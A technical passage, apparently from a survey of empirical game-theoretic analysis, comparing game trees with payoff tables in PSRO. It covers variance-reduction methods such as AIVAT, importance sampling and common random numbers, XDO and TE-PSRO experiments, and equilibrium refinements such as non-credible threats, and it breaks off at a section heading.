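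In the earlier GAME1 example, A has probability 0.7, and Player 2 earns 4 after A and 1 after B. Let W be 1 if A occurs and 0 otherwise, and let c be the difference between the two payoffs, 3. Subtracting c(W − 0.7) from each run's payoff corrects a run with A to 4 − 3 × 0.3 = 3.1 and a run with B to 1 + 3 × 0.7 = 3.1. Only the noise at the leaves remains, so the variance of a run falls from 1.99 to 0.10.

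The analyst in GAME1 doesn't know the probability of A, but can estimate it from the runs of every profile that shares Player 1's action. In the earlier ten-run example, the plain average was 95.9, A occurred in 60% of the profile's own runs and in 55% of all 20 runs, and the average payoffs after A and B differed by 4. The corrected average is

95.9 − 4 × (0.60 − 0.55) = 95.7

which is exactly the tree estimate. The two agree whenever no other profile has runs at the same leaves. Pooling the counts of a chance event is therefore open to anyone with a payoff table and a log of events.

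### Corrections at every move

Longer games have many chance events, and players who randomize add luck of their own. Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2017), in *AIVAT*, developed a method for this setting and tested it on poker. It needs the probabilities of all chance events, the full strategy of at least one player, and a value function, which is a rough guess at what a player can expect to earn from each position. At each chance event, and at each move by a player whose strategy is known, the method adds

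correction = (average guess over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability) − (guess for the outcome that occurred)

Over many runs, the second term averages to the first, so each correction has a mean of zero and the estimate is unbiased even if the guesses are poor. Suppose the analyst of the GAME1 profile guesses 3 for the position after A and 1 for the one after B. The average guess is 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 1 = 2.4.

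| Event | Probability | Expected payoff | Guess | Correction | Corrected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 4 | 3 | −0.6 | 3.4 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | +1.4 | 2.4 |

The corrected payoffs still average 3.1, but they differ by 1 instead of 3, so the variance from chance falls from 1.89 to 0.21. Bad guesses can increase the variance. With guesses of 1 for A and 4 for B, the corrected payoffs would be 4.9 and −1.1, which still average 3.1 but have a variance of 7.56.

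When a run has several events, their corrections are added together. If every guess is exact, each correction cancels the change in expected payoff at that event, and every run has the same corrected payoff.

AIVAT also averages over private information, an idea from *Strategy Evaluation in Extensive Games with Importance Sampling* (Bowling, Johanson and colleagues, 2008). A player's opponents can't see its cards, so they would have acted the same way if it had made the same bets with different cards. One hand of poker can therefore also be used to calculate what the player would have earned with other cards. AIVAT weights each alternative in proportion to the probability that the player would have held those cards and made those moves.

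The same method works outside poker. Suppose a negotiator's outside offer is equally likely to be high or low. The negotiator makes a certain proposal with probability 0.9 if the outside offer is high and 0.3 if it is low, and acceptance is worth 6 to the negotiator if the outside offer is high and 2 if it is low. If the outside offer is high in one run and the other side accepts the proposal, the plain average counts that run as 6. The weighted version counts it as (0.9 × 6 + 0.3 × 2) / (0.9 + 0.3) = 5.

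Burch and colleagues measured how much each ingredient contributed, using a million hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in which a program played against itself:

| Estimator | Standard deviation per hand, in chips | Hands needed, relative to raw winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Raw winnings | 25.96 | 1 |
| Corrections for chance only | 21.29 | 0.67 |
| The same, with averaging over private cards | 16.07 | 0.38 |
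| AIVAT, one player's strategy known | 8.10 | 0.10 |

The standard deviation fell by 68%, so the same precision took about a tenth as many hands. The value function was crude because it came from a very small version of the game that couldn't distinguish most card situations.

In Leduc hold'em, when both players used equilibrium strategies and the value function came from those strategies, AIVAT removed 99.8% of the standard deviation with only one player's strategy known. Against an opponent who called or raised at random, the values were less accurate and the reduction was 75%. Adding the opponent's strategy lowered the reduction to 69%, because the extra corrections relied on values that were wrong for that opponent.

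Reducing the number of hands needed has mattered most in matches against people, who can't play a million hands. Burch and colleagues report in the 2018 version of their paper that AIVAT cut the standard deviation by 85% in a match between the poker program DeepStack and professionals, so 44 times fewer hands were needed for the same precision. Eleven professionals each completed the full 3,000 hands, and Schmid reports in *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) that DeepStack beat ten of them by a statistically significant margin. An earlier match between the program Claudico and four professionals took 80,000 hands, and its result was still on the edge of statistical significance.

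An analyst running simulations has an advantage over the organizers of those matches, because the analyst usually has access to all players' strategies. Averaging over private information takes extra computation, however, because the analyst must compute what each strategy would have done in situations that didn't occur.

### Value functions fitted to the results

The proof that AIVAT is unbiased holds for any value function that the analyst chose without looking at the runs it will correct. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) showed what can happen when this condition is broken, by treating the value function's estimate for every position as a free parameter in 10,000 published hands played by the poker program Pluribus and human professionals.

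Choosing the guesses to minimize the variance of the corrected results made every player appear to have won more than 2,000 thousandths of a big blind (a forced bet) per hand, even though winnings in poker must come from other players at the table. Poker players consider even 100 thousandths per hand immense. Choosing the guesses to make each player's result as significant as possible in either direction produced both an apparent win and an apparent loss for each of the 14 players, with p-values below 10⁻⁶⁰.

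With that many free parameters, the fitted corrections no longer average zero over the hands being evaluated. Kim and Sandholm recommend fixing the value function before seeing the evaluation data. In their later tests, they divided the hands into ten parts and corrected each part with a value function trained on the other nine. They know of no published AIVAT result that broke the rule. In the original analysis of Pluribus, which used AIVAT properly, the raw results showed a loss of 70 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 88 thousandths. AIVAT estimated a gain of 48 thousandths, with a standard error of 25.

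Kim and Sandholm also propose giving less weight to hands where the value function's estimates are less certain. This reduced their estimator's standard error from 99 to 75, equivalent to using 43% fewer hands for the same precision. But without weights, the estimator was less precise than the raw results, which had a standard error of 88. Compared with the raw results, the weighted estimator needs about 27% fewer hands. The weights can also introduce bias if they are correlated with the payoffs, although the estimated bias here was only 3.

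The rule is rarely a problem for a payoff table. Fitting a single constant c to hundreds of runs does little harm, and in PSRO the runs from earlier iterations can supply a value function for the next. Even a simplified game tree can supply one. The earlier tree that merged offers of 2 and 4 valued both at 3, but using it only as a value function would cause no lasting error. A proposer who always offers 2 has no randomness to correct, so its average stays at 2. The correction does require the right probabilities for every event it covers, including events whose probabilities depend on details the tree omits.

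### Reusing runs of another strategy

Corrections make each run more informative about the profile that produced it. Importance sampling uses it for other profiles too. If a player used strategy σ′ in a run and the analyst wants to know how strategy σ would have done, the payoff gets the weight

weight = product over the player's moves of (probability under σ) / (probability under σ′)

The probability of the whole run also includes chance events and the other players' moves, but those factors are the same under both strategies and cancel, so the analyst needs to know only the one player's two strategies. The average of weight × payoff is unbiased if σ′ has some chance of taking every action that σ might take.

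The weights become more extreme as the game gets longer. Suppose σ′ chooses between two actions with equal probability at every move, and σ chooses them with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. Each move multiplies the weight by 1.4 or 0.6, and the average squared factor is 0.5 × 1.96 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 1.16. After T moves, the average squared weight is 1.16^T, and n reused runs are worth roughly n / 1.16^T direct ones:

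| Moves by the player | Average squared weight | What 1,000 reused runs are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.4 | 227 |
| 20 | 19 | 51 |
| 50 | 1,670 | less than 1 |

Bowling and colleagues found the same problem in real poker programs. They recorded a million hands for each of three programs against a common opponent, and used each record to evaluate the other two. The standard deviation was about 5,100 thousandths of a small bet per hand for direct play, and between 20,559 and 244,469 for basic importance sampling. Importance sampling was also biased, because some programs never made certain plays.

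Averaging over private cards solved most of this problem. The weight's denominator is then the probability of the observed bets summed over all the cards the player might have held, which is rarely tiny. In one case, this change alone cut the standard deviation from 62,543 to 8,518. Adding corrections for chance and for hands the player could have folded earlier brought the standard deviation to between 1,816 and 2,857 for all the reused records. This made evaluating a program from another program's hands more precise than averaging the winnings from its own hands.

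*ESCHER* (2022), a method for solving large games, avoids the weights altogether by estimating the value of each position directly. Its regret estimates had a variance orders of magnitude lower than those of rival methods, and its lead over them grew with the size of the game.

Importance sampling helps little even in GAME1, where each player moves only once. A profile can reuse any run in which Player 2 made the reply that the profile prescribes. With five possible replies to each event, a fifth of the runs after each event qualify, so each qualifying run gets a weight of 5. In the earlier setting (500 runs per profile, noise variance 0.1, A and B equally likely), suppose the payoffs are 4 after A and 2 after B. The standard error is then 0.041, barely better than the plain average's 0.047. The weighted total depends on how many qualifying runs happen to include A, which is random. Adding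 10 to every payoff, which changes nothing in the game, would raise the standard error to 0.165. Averaging the payoffs at each leaf and weighting those averages by the observed frequencies of the events removes this problem and gives the tree estimate.

### Giving every profile the same luck

Equilibrium calculations depend on differences between payoffs, and a difference can be accurate even when both payoffs are off. Common random numbers exploit this. The analyst draws one set of private values and chance outcomes and runs every profile on it, then repeats with another set. The variance of a difference between payoffs X and Y is

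Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 × Cov(X, Y)

Separate draws make the covariance zero. Shared draws usually make it positive, because a lucky set of valuations helps a bidder whichever strategy it uses. *Cord* (2026), a paper on text generation, gives a short proof that for two options sampled from the same distribution, sharing the randomness reduces the variance of their difference by twice the variance of the average result given the shared draw. For two different profiles, sharing can increase the variance if luck that helps one hurts the other.

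In the earlier GAME1 case, Player 2 changes only its reply to A and earns 0.5 less when A occurs. The standard error of the estimated loss is 0.059 with separate draws, but 0.023 if both profiles face the same sequence of events with independent payoff noise. Player 1's actions change the probability of A, so to compare two of them, the analyst draws one random number between 0 and 1 for both and lets A occur under each action if the number is below that action's probability of A. Two actions with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6 then lead to the same event 90% of the time, compared with 54% for separate draws.

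Sharing randomness between simulated games requires control over the simulator's random numbers, but no event log or value function. Poker tournaments use a version called duplicate hands, in which two players replay the same deals with their seats swapped. Schmid describes the improvement as modest, partly because each pair of hands counts as one observation. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) found that sharing randomness between language models can reduce the number of samples needed to compare them on benchmarks.

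That study also found that sharing random numbers can change the rankings when evaluators compare two models' answers head to head. Similarly, two players in the same run of a game shouldn't share the random numbers used to sample their choices, because their moves would become correlated and they would be playing a different game. Two profiles can still share random numbers across separate runs.

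Common random numbers don't make any single entry in the table more accurate, so they don't change the 2ε limit on regret. An analyst using the bootstrap will see their benefit only by resampling whole sets of draws across all profiles, because resampling each profile separately discards the correlation between profiles and overstates the uncertainty.

### Filling cells by regression

In regression, the analyst fits a function to the table that predicts payoffs from the strategies in a profile, then uses it to smooth noisy cells or fill empty ones. This requires no record of events, but payoffs must change in a regular way from one profile to the next.

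In one example from their auctions, Wellman and colleagues estimate what a bidder would earn by bidding 0.4 of the added value against two rivals at 0.3. They average its payoffs from bidding 0.3 and 0.5, which gives 47.85. Simulating the 0.4 bid ten thousand times gave 50.48. The error of about 2.6 comes from assuming that the payoff changes linearly between 0.3 and 0.5, so more runs at those two bids wouldn't remove it.

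Vorobeychik and colleagues were the first to fit payoff functions to simulation data, in 2007. According to *Learning Equilibria of Games via Payoff Queries* (2013), they judged a fitted function by whether it correctly predicted the players' behaviour rather than by its payoff error.

In games with many interchangeable players, the main obstacle is the number of cells in the table. A game with twenty such players and five strategies has 10,626 distinct profiles. Sokota and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to predict the payoff to one player who uses a given strategy while everyone else follows the same randomized strategy. Equilibrium calculations need this payoff, and the network predicts it without summing over thousands of profiles. According to *Learning Bayesian Game Families, with Application to Mechanism Design* (2025), Gatchel and Wiedenbeck later trained one model on a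 family of related games and got more accurate payoffs from less data than with a separate model for each game.

All of these methods can bias the payoff estimates. As with merging leaves in a game tree, the analyst accepts some bias in return for less noise, and has to check the fit on held-out runs.

### When pooling over shared states helps

Reinforcement learning involves a similar choice between tree and table. A Monte Carlo estimate of a position's value averages the total rewards of all runs that passed through that position, as a payoff table does for a profile. Temporal-difference learning estimates the value of intermediate positions from every run that reached them, then uses those estimates to value earlier positions, as a game tree does.

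Cheikhi and Russo (2023), in *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*, compare Monte Carlo and temporal-difference estimates using the example of a website that tests 100 page designs. Some visitors click through to a checkout page, and a few of those buy. The Monte Carlo estimate for a design is the share of its visitors who buy. The temporal-difference estimate is the design's click rate multiplied by the checkout page's purchase rate, which is calculated from the visitors to all 100 designs. With invented rates of 20% for clicks and 5% for purchases, the temporal-difference estimate has a twentieth of the Monte Carlo estimate's variance.

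Their main theorem gives the ratio for any process with a finite number of states in which the future depends only on the current state. With enough data,

squared error of temporal difference / squared error of Monte Carlo = average share of the runs through later states that came from the starting state

The average gives more weight to later states that the process visits often and that contribute a lot of the variance. If every run through the important later states comes from the same start, the ratio is 1 and there is no gain.

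The theorem doesn't cover GAME1 directly, because what happens after A depends on Player 2's strategy, but the same rule gives the right answer. With five replies to each event, a profile supplies 1/25 of the runs through its chance event and 1/5 of the runs at each of its leaves. In the earlier setting, chance contributes 1.0 to the variance and noise 0.1, so the ratio is

(1.0 × 1/25 + 0.1 × 1/5) / 1.1 = 0.055

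The standard error therefore falls by a factor of 4.3, as the direct calculation found.

Cheikhi and Russo also show why temporal-difference estimation helps more with differences between values than with single values. Once two runs reach the same state, they have the same expected future, so any error in that state's estimated value cancels in the difference. Only the steps before the runs meet add to the error. In a simulated process with 120 steps and five states at each step, temporal-difference estimation cut squared error to about a fifth for single values and to as little as a hundredth for differences.

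The gain depends on pooling runs that reach the same state, regardless of how they got there. If the purchase rate at the checkout depends on the page design, the pooled estimate is biased. Recording the design as part of the state avoids this bias, but then no two designs share a state and the gain disappears. A game tree also avoids the bias, because each position records the entire path from the root. Branches that follow different actions by Player 1 never rejoin, so the tree pools runs across strategies but not across those actions.

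### How much of the tree's gain a table can recover

The standard errors for GAME1 with five replies to each event can be compared using the same 500 runs per profile.

| Estimate | Payoff of one profile | Loss from changing the reply to A |
|---|---|---|
| Table of plain averages | 0.047 | 0.059 |
| Table with common random events | 0.047 | 0.023 |
| Table corrected with pooled counts of A | 0.017 | 0.020 |
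| Game tree | 0.011 | 0.007 |

The corrected table achieves 92% of the tree's reduction in the variance of a profile's payoff. It does not pool payoffs at shared leaves, so the noise there still contributes fully to its error. This matters more for the difference, which the tree still estimates three times as accurately. Where chance dominates, the table's payoff error is close to the tree's. In the earlier GAME2 example with three replies to each event, correcting for both events would reduce the table's standard error to 22% of the plain average's, compared with 17% for the tree.

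An analyst could close the remaining gap by averaging each leaf's payoffs over all profiles and entering these tree estimates in the table. The table and tree would then have identical payoffs, and the analyst could still use an ordinary table solver, which in GAME2 took minutes while some tree solvers took hours. The gain in payoff accuracy therefore comes from how the analyst uses the event log and doesn't require solving the game as a tree. However, the tree also lets players combine replies from different strategies, which correcting existing cells doesn't.

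These are calculations for small games with the right event log. No published experiment appears to have used the same runs to compare the tree with a table that uses control variates, common random numbers or pooled counts.

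## Adding new strategies to a tree and to a table

Correcting a table's cells improves the payoff estimates for strategies already in the model. PSRO also has to find new strategies, which it does by training a best response for each player in every round. A tree and a table differ in what a new strategy adds to them and in how many simulation runs it needs.

In a two-player table, giving each player one new strategy adds a row and a column. If each player already had k strategies, that makes 2k + 1 new cells, all of which need runs. Suppose the loop starts with one strategy per player and does 100 runs per round. Round 10 adds 21 cells, with about five runs each, and round 30 adds 61, with fewer than two each.

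In a tree, a new strategy adds edges. Suppose Player 2 in GAME1 has the strategy "4 after A, 9 after B", and training produces "7 after A, 2 after B". The table now has two strategies for Player 2, while the tree has four, because either reply to A can be combined with either reply to B. Nobody trained "4 after A, 2 after B" or "7 after A, 9 after B" as a whole, but the equilibrium solver can use both, and, as shown earlier, runs of the trained strategies can supply payoff estimates for them. With three edges at each of five information sets, a player has 3^5 = 243 strategies.

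### Mixing at every decision point

The extra combinations matter most when players have to randomize. With a table, a player picks one whole strategy at random before play starts. If Player 2 has only the two trained strategies above, it must reply 4 to A exactly as often as it replies 9 to B. With a tree, it can randomize each reply separately, for example replying 4 to A 80% of the time and 9 to B 30% of the time. Kuhn's theorem shows that the two ways of randomizing are equivalent when every possible strategy is available, but a PSRO model contains only a few of them.

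In *XDO*, McAleer, Wang and colleagues (2021) used this difference to design extensive-form double oracle, a new version of the loop. At each information set, a player may take any action that at least one of its trained strategies takes there, and the solver chooses the probabilities of these actions separately at each set.

McAleer and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game in which Player 1 chooses one of two games of rock-paper-scissors. Both players know the choice and then pick their moves simultaneously. A whole strategy for Player 2 specifies a move for each game, so Player 2 has 3 × 3 = 9 strategies. They ran PSRO 150 times from random starting strategies, and it added all nine in 122 of them. Player 2 needs only three, playing rock in both games, paper in both or scissors in both, each with probability 1/3. But PSRO trains against the equilibria of unfinished models, and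 the best responses to those are usually other combinations. If Player 2 can mix strategies at each decision point, any set that includes every move at least once in each game is enough.

In other games, a table needs many strategies however well the analyst chooses them. Suppose chance picks one of k small games with n actions each, and the payoffs differ slightly, so each small game needs its own mix of actions. An equilibrium strategy then has n − 1 free probabilities per small game, or k(n − 1) in all, while a mixture of m whole strategies has only m − 1 adjustable weights. McAleer and colleagues use this count to prove that PSRO needs at least k(n − 1) + 1 rounds in some games of this kind. XDO needs at most 2n, because it can add an action in every small game in the same round. With ten small games of three actions each, PSRO needs at least 21 rounds and XDO at most 6.

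In any finite two-player zero-sum game, XDO takes at most as many rounds as the two players have information sets (counting the ends of the game). This limit holds because, in every round but the last, at least one player's best response uses an action that the model lacked, which adds at least one new information set. The best known limit on PSRO's rounds is the number of whole strategies, which grows exponentially with the number of information sets. Both methods often take far fewer rounds than these limits.

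In Leduc hold'em, XDO was less exploitable after 7 rounds than PSRO was after 150. Besides mixing strategies differently, XDO calculated payoffs from the known rules, while PSRO estimated them from 100 simulated games per pairing, so sampling error may explain part of the gap.

McAleer and colleagues also built a neural version of XDO, in which a player chooses at every information set which of its trained policies makes the next move. They tested it on Leduc hold'em with 20 copies of every action. It beat PSRO by a smaller margin than the original XDO had, because it spent a large share of its simulated play on solving the model rather than on training new policies. Their totals leave out the 3,000 games per pairing that they used to fill PSRO's table, so they understate how much simulated play PSRO needed.

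Fewer rounds don't guarantee less computation. Tang, Dinh and colleagues (2023) point out in *Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle for Extensive-Form Games* that XDO needs a more accurate solution in every round. The solver's guaranteed error shrinks with the square root of the number of steps, so halving the permitted error takes four times as many steps. Halving it every round for ten rounds multiplies the steps by about a million. Tang and colleagues prove that the total can be exponential in the number of information sets. In their poker tests, McAleer and colleagues lowered the permitted error by only 2% per round, which multiplies the steps by about 57 over 100 rounds. Tang and colleagues' alternative computes best responses at regular intervals instead of waiting for an accuracy target, and its computation grows only polynomially.

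XDO works best when players must randomize at many decision points but need only a few actions at each. If the equilibrium uses most of the actions, the model grows until it is nearly the full game, and solving the full game from the start would be faster.

### Adding a policy at selected information sets

XDO adds a best response at every information set. In tree-exploiting PSRO (TE-PSRO), where edges can stand for learned policies, this would make the tree grow too fast. Konicki and colleagues report in their 2025 study that it would produce as many as 3,000 to 4,000 information sets after only five rounds. They therefore add each new policy at no more than M of the player's information sets. A round has five steps:

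1. Solve the current tree to get a target profile.
2. For each player, use deep reinforcement learning in the full simulator to train a policy against the other player's part of the target.
3. Score each of the player's information sets by how much the new policy would help there.
4. Sample M information sets, favouring those with high scores, and add an edge for the policy at each.
5. Divide a fixed number of runs among the new strategy profiles, and update the tree's payoff estimates.

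The score in step 3 is

score = (probability that the target profile reaches the information set) × (payoff from using the new policy there − payoff from keeping the target strategy)

A policy that gains 2 at an information set reached in 10% of runs scores 0.2. One that gains 0.5 at an information set reached in 80% of runs scores 0.4, so it is more likely to be selected.

The sampling rule only weakly favors information sets with higher scores. It gives each set a probability proportional to e^score (a softmax with a temperature of 1). Suppose a player has 100 information sets, one with a score of 1 and the rest with scores of 0. The first draw picks the highest-scoring set with probability e/(e + 99), or about 2.7%, compared with about 1% for each of the others. In a large tree, it may therefore take many rounds to add a useful policy at the information set where it would help most.

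Adding edges at only M information sets slows the growth in the number of strategies. A player with two edges at each of five information sets has 32 strategies. Adding a third edge at one set raises the number to 48, while adding one at every set raises it to 243. A new edge can also create more information sets below it, because the players may have more decisions to make after the new policy has acted.

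### The rules of BARGAIN and GenGoof

Konicki and colleagues tested the procedure on two games. In BARGAIN, the negotiation over five to seven items introduced earlier, each player has private values for the three item types, and the whole collection is worth 10 to each player. Every type is worth something to at least one player, and at least one type is worth something to both. Each player's outside offer is a private set of items, which counts as high if it is worth more than 5.

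Each player has one turn in each of up to five rounds, and can accept the latest offer, walk away or make a new offer. Payoffs shrink by 1% with each round of delay. A deal worth 6 to a player without delay is worth 0.99² × 6 = 5.88 in the third round. If someone walks away in that round, a player with an outside offer worth 5 receives 0.99³ × 5 = 4.85.

GenGoof is a simplified version of the card game Goofspiel. The tested version has the same three-round structure as GAME3, but players can repeat actions, so they always have four to choose from. The number of possible chance events still falls from four to three to two. Each combination of an event and the two players' actions gives each player a reward between 0 and 10, and a player's final payoff is the sum of its three rewards. The full tree has 64 × 48 × 32 = 98,304 leaves, and each player has 4 + 192 + 6,144 = 6,340 information sets.

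### Regret in BARGAIN

In BARGAIN, Konicki and colleagues allowed 100 payoff runs per round. They tried M = 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. For each combination of M and equilibrium solvers, they ran 25 trials, spread over five sets of items, values and outside offers. Each trial lasted up to 30 rounds and stopped early if the new best responses improved on the current solution by 0.1 or less.

The tree version reached lower regret than the table version even with M = 1. M = 4 and M = 8 gave the best results. With a smaller M, useful policies enter the tree slowly. With M = 16, the tree covers more strategies early on but spreads the same runs more thinly. Konicki and colleagues offer this explanation as an intuition and did not measure the payoff errors in BARGAIN. Their significance tests compare solvers, not values of M.

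According to the paper, the number of runs per profile doesn't depend on M. This partly conflicts with the explanation, because if the total budget of runs is fixed and a larger M creates more new profiles, each profile must get fewer runs.

The tree version also needed less time and memory. These are the highest figures from any trial in which Konicki and colleagues used ordinary Nash equilibria both to choose training targets and to evaluate the model:

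| Model | Longest running time | Most memory |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, M = 1 | 10 hours | 6.2 GB |
| Tree, M = 2 | 12 hours | 12 GB |
| Tree, M = 4 | 11 hours | 12 GB |
| Tree, M = 8 | 19 hours | 10 GB |
| Tree, M = 16 | 31 hours | 11 GB |
| Payoff table | 80 hours | 20 GB |

Trials could end early, so the table version may have taken longer partly because it went through more rounds.

In 2026, Konicki and colleagues reran the tree version on BARGAIN in 25 new trials. Regret fell to about zero at both M = 4 and M = 8, but the study compared only solvers for the tree and did not include a payoff table.

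### Why smaller trees did better in GenGoof

In GenGoof, with 200 runs per round, trees that left out the last one or two chance events tended to do best. The likely reason is the limit M, because the loop adds only single actions, not whole policies, where the tree includes a game round's event. A player has 6,144 information sets in the game's third round alone, and 30 rounds of the loop with M = 4 add at most 120 actions. A whole policy can still respond to an event that the tree leaves out, because the event still occurs in the simulator.

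Better pooling of chance events can't explain this result. A reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 10 has a variance of 8.33. The probability that two independent draws of a round's event agree averages 0.4 with four possible events, 0.5 with three and 0.67 with two. For randomly chosen strategies, each event therefore adds the following to the variance of a run through its own round's rewards:

- first event: 8.33 × (1 − 0.4) = 5.0
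- second event: 8.33 × (1 − 0.5) = 4.2
- third event: 8.33 × (1 − 0.67) = 2.8

A tree with only the first event tended to do better than the full version, even though it can't pool counts of the other two events, which account for 58% of this variance. What could be added to the model therefore seems to have mattered more than how well the tree corrected for luck. The evidence is limited because Konicki and colleagues ran only five trials per setting and did not report payoff errors for this game. They expect that including more events would help if the loop could add best responses at every information set.

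### Separating the causes of lower regret

The tree's advantage over the table in BARGAIN has at least three possible causes. The tree may estimate payoffs more accurately. It also gives players more strategies, because they can combine edges from different best responses. And its equilibria differ from the table's, so the next best responses train against different opponents. Konicki and colleagues noted in 2022 that this last difference builds up, so that after several rounds the two models usually no longer contain the same trained strategies.

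The XDO proofs assume exact payoffs, so they show that mixing at each decision point can help even without any gain in accuracy. They don't separate the effect of the richer strategy space from that of the change in training targets, because one leads to the other. The 2022 experiments don't isolate the effect of payoff accuracy on regret either.

The BARGAIN comparison changed all three at once. Sampling error alone could have distorted the table version's results. If payoffs had a standard deviation of 2, for example, a cell with five runs would have a standard error of 0.9, nine times the improvement required for the loop to continue. The results for different values of M don't settle the question either, because M affects accuracy, the available strategies and the training targets together.

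Regret figures also depend on how the analyst picks a profile from the model. Wang, Ma and Wellman (2022), in *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, show this with a symmetric zero-sum game that has three strategies. These are the payoffs to the row player:

| | Strategy 1 | Strategy 2 | Strategy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | 0 | −0.1 | −3 |
| Strategy 2 | 0.1 | 0 | 2 |
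| Strategy 3 | 3 | −2 | 0 |

Suppose two versions of PSRO have each found strategies 1 and 3. One reports the equilibrium of its model, in which both players use strategy 3. Either player could gain 2 by switching to strategy 2, so their regrets add up to 4. The other reports an equal mix of the two strategies, from which either player could gain 1.5, so the regrets add up to 3. The second version appears to have explored better, although both models contain the same strategies. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend using the same solver to evaluate every model.

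Where possible, the preferred measure is the lowest regret in the true game of any profile in each model. In this example, that profile has a total regret of about 2.4, and each player uses strategy 3 about 59% of the time. Adding strategies to the model can't raise this minimum, so it measures what the strategies cover, independently of the payoff estimates or the solver. It is hard to compute in large games because it requires finding best responses to every candidate profile.

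An analyst could separate the causes by recording the best responses from one PSRO run and using them, with a single set of simulation data, to build three models:

- a table of plain averages
- a table with the same strategies, but with payoffs estimated from the tree
- a tree that can also combine edges from different best responses

The difference in regret between the two tables would show the effect of more accurate payoffs, and the difference between the second table and the tree would show the effect of the extra combinations. The analyst could then train best responses separately for each model to see how much the choice of targets adds.

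### Sharing training runs between players

Estimating payoffs took only a small part of the simulation in BARGAIN. Konicki and colleagues trained each best response for 150,000 steps. A negotiation has at most ten turns, so training both players took at least 30,000 negotiations per round, compared with 100 for payoffs. Using ten times as many payoff runs would have increased the total by at most about 3%. It would have made the table more accurate, but the table's players still couldn't have combined parts of different strategies. When training takes up this much of the simulation, saving training runs matters more than saving payoff runs.

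Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, reduce the simulation needed for training by sharing data between players. Standard PSRO simulates separate training runs for each player. In their method, all players follow the current target profile while the analyst records their play, then trains each player's best response on the same recording. With two players, this halves the number of training runs.

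The recording mostly covers situations that the current strategies already reach. A best response may need to try something else, and the data can't show what would happen. In Kuhn poker, a very small game, the method stayed close to standard PSRO. In Leduc hold'em, it stopped improving at a higher exploitability.

Bighashdel and colleagues tested three remedies. The most cautious changes a player's behaviour only where the recording has enough data, and it improved the results modestly. Another makes players explore while the analyst records, by moving at random or sometimes following the policy currently in training. The third returns to separate training every few rounds.

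Among the versions that always share data, following the policy being trained worked best. When this was done at half of all moves, exploitability came close to that of standard PSRO. Over 100 rounds of Leduc hold'em, with 10,000 episodes for each best response, standard PSRO needed 2 million training episodes and this version 1 million. Adding separate training every tenth round raised the total to about 1.1 million and matched standard PSRO.

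The theoretical guarantee for exploration is weak at that setting. Bighashdel and colleagues state that if players explore with probability δ, payoffs span a range R, and training comes within ε of the best response to the exploring opponents, the final regret is at most

ε + 2Rδ

With δ = 0.5, the second term equals R, the full range of possible payoffs, so the guarantee rules nothing out. The proof also treats δ as the probability of exploring once per run, but players can explore at every move. With δ = 0.1 and ten moves, 65% of runs include at least one exploratory move. The stated limit may therefore be too low for long games.

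Shared training doesn't reduce the number of runs needed to estimate payoffs. It doesn't require a payoff table, so an analyst could combine it with a tree. If the players follow only policies already in the tree, their training runs could also improve the payoff estimates at existing leaves. Exploratory moves would break that condition, and the recorded runs can't supply payoffs for the edges that the new policies add.

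## Equilibrium concepts that need a tree

PSRO trains new strategies against an equilibrium of the current model, and many games have several equilibria. With a game tree, the analyst can reject some of them by checking what players would do at each decision, including decisions that equilibrium play never reaches. A payoff table doesn't record those decisions, so it doesn't allow this check even if its payoffs are exact.

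### A threat nobody would carry out

Suppose two players have 10 to divide, and Player 2 announces that it will walk away unless it gets 8. Player 1 can meet the demand, which ends the negotiation, or offer 2. Player 2 can accept the 2 or walk away, which leaves each player with an outside offer worth 1. The table lists Player 1's payoff first:

| | Player 2 would accept 2 | Player 2 would walk away |
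|---|---|---|
| Player 1 meets the demand | 2, 8 | 2, 8 |
| Player 1 offers 2 | 8, 2 | 1, 1 |

In one Nash equilibrium, Player 1 offers 2 and Player 2 accepts. In another, Player 1 meets the demand because Player 2 would otherwise walk away. Player 1 would lose 1 by offering 2 instead, and Player 2 earns 8 whatever it plans to do about a low offer, so both have zero regret. But if Player 1 did offer 2, Player 2 would earn 2 by accepting and only 1 by walking away, so game theorists call the threat to walk away non-credible. Hillas and Kohlberg (1996), in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*, discuss a game of the same form and credit Reinhard Selten with the key insight, in 1965, that two irrational expectations can each make the other look rational.

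The same table would also describe a game in which Player 2 programs its reply into a machine before Player 1 moves, and only the tree distinguishes the two games. When the reply is programmed in advance, the threat is real because Player 2 can't reconsider, so an analyst studying fixed programs may have good reason to keep the second equilibrium.

An analyst with only the table can still test for weak strategies. Accepting 2 never earns Player 2 less than walking away and sometimes earns more, so the analyst could delete the second column. This doesn't always work. In another of Hillas and Kohlberg's games, Player 1 can stop and earn 5, or continue to a second stage in which both players choose at once:

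| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 8, 5 | 0, 0 | 6, 3 |
| D | 0, 0 | 7, 6 | 6, 3 |

If Player 2 plans to mix L and C equally, Player 1 expects at most 4 from continuing, so stopping is part of a Nash equilibrium. But that mix is never a best response in the second stage, because when L and C are equally good for Player 2, each earns about 2.7, while R earns 3. Every equilibrium of the second stage gives Player 1 at least 6, so Player 1 should continue. No strategy in the full table dominates another, so deleting dominated strategies can't remove the equilibrium in which Player 1 stops.

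Proper equilibrium is a stricter test for tables. It must survive small mistakes by the players, where mistakes that reduce a player's payoff more are far less likely than those that reduce it less. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 2* of an MIT course, cites a theorem that such an equilibrium is also credible in any tree that produces the same table, apart from duplicate strategies.

Sampling error can make this test unreliable too. In the bargaining example, both cells in the top row describe the same deal, but the analyst estimates them from separate runs. If Player 2's estimated payoffs are 7.97 and 8.02, planning to walk away looks slightly better. Each player would then lose by switching alone from the threat equilibrium, which makes it proper. If the two estimates are equally noisy, this happens about half the time, however many runs the analyst adds. In the tree, both cells correspond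 to the same leaf, so their estimated payoffs are exactly equal.

### Subgame perfect equilibrium

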